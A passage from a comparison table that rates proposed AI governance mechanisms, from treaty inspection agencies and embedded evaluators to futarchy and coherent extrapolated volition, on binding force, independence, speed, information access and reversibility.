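| Inspection agency | Binding by treaty, but weak against great powers | High, though governments have their own interests | Days for an inspection, months or years for a penalty | Good at known sites, poor at secret ones | Moderate, since countries can leave |
| Joint project | Binding on its own staff | Low, because the overseers own the project | Fast once members agree | Very good | Low if it gains a decisive lead |
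| UN scientific panel | Advisory | Fairly high | About a year per report | Mostly published research | High |
| SAFA | Depends on members' consent | Low unless outsiders control its board | Possibly weeks | Potentially good for members' models | High at first, lower if it becomes a condition of doing business |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Low to moderate, since companies choose their auditors | Fast inside a company | Good, but filtered by the company | High |
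| Embedded evaluators | Advisory | Moderate, and dependent on access | Weeks to months | Potentially very good, limited at OpenAI so far | High |
| Futarchy | Binding if a law adopts it | Moderate, since insiders can trade | Fast to set prices, slow to learn the results | Good if insiders trade | High for ordinary policies, none after extinction |
| AI advisers | Advisory | Low if a developer supplies them | Very fast | As good as the files they receive | High until people depend on them |
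| Long reflection | Binding on irreversible steps | Depends on who enforces it | Deliberately slow | Improves with time | High for the choices it postpones, low for its enforcer |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Binding through the AI itself | Depends on the programmers | Very fast once running | Very good in theory | Very low |
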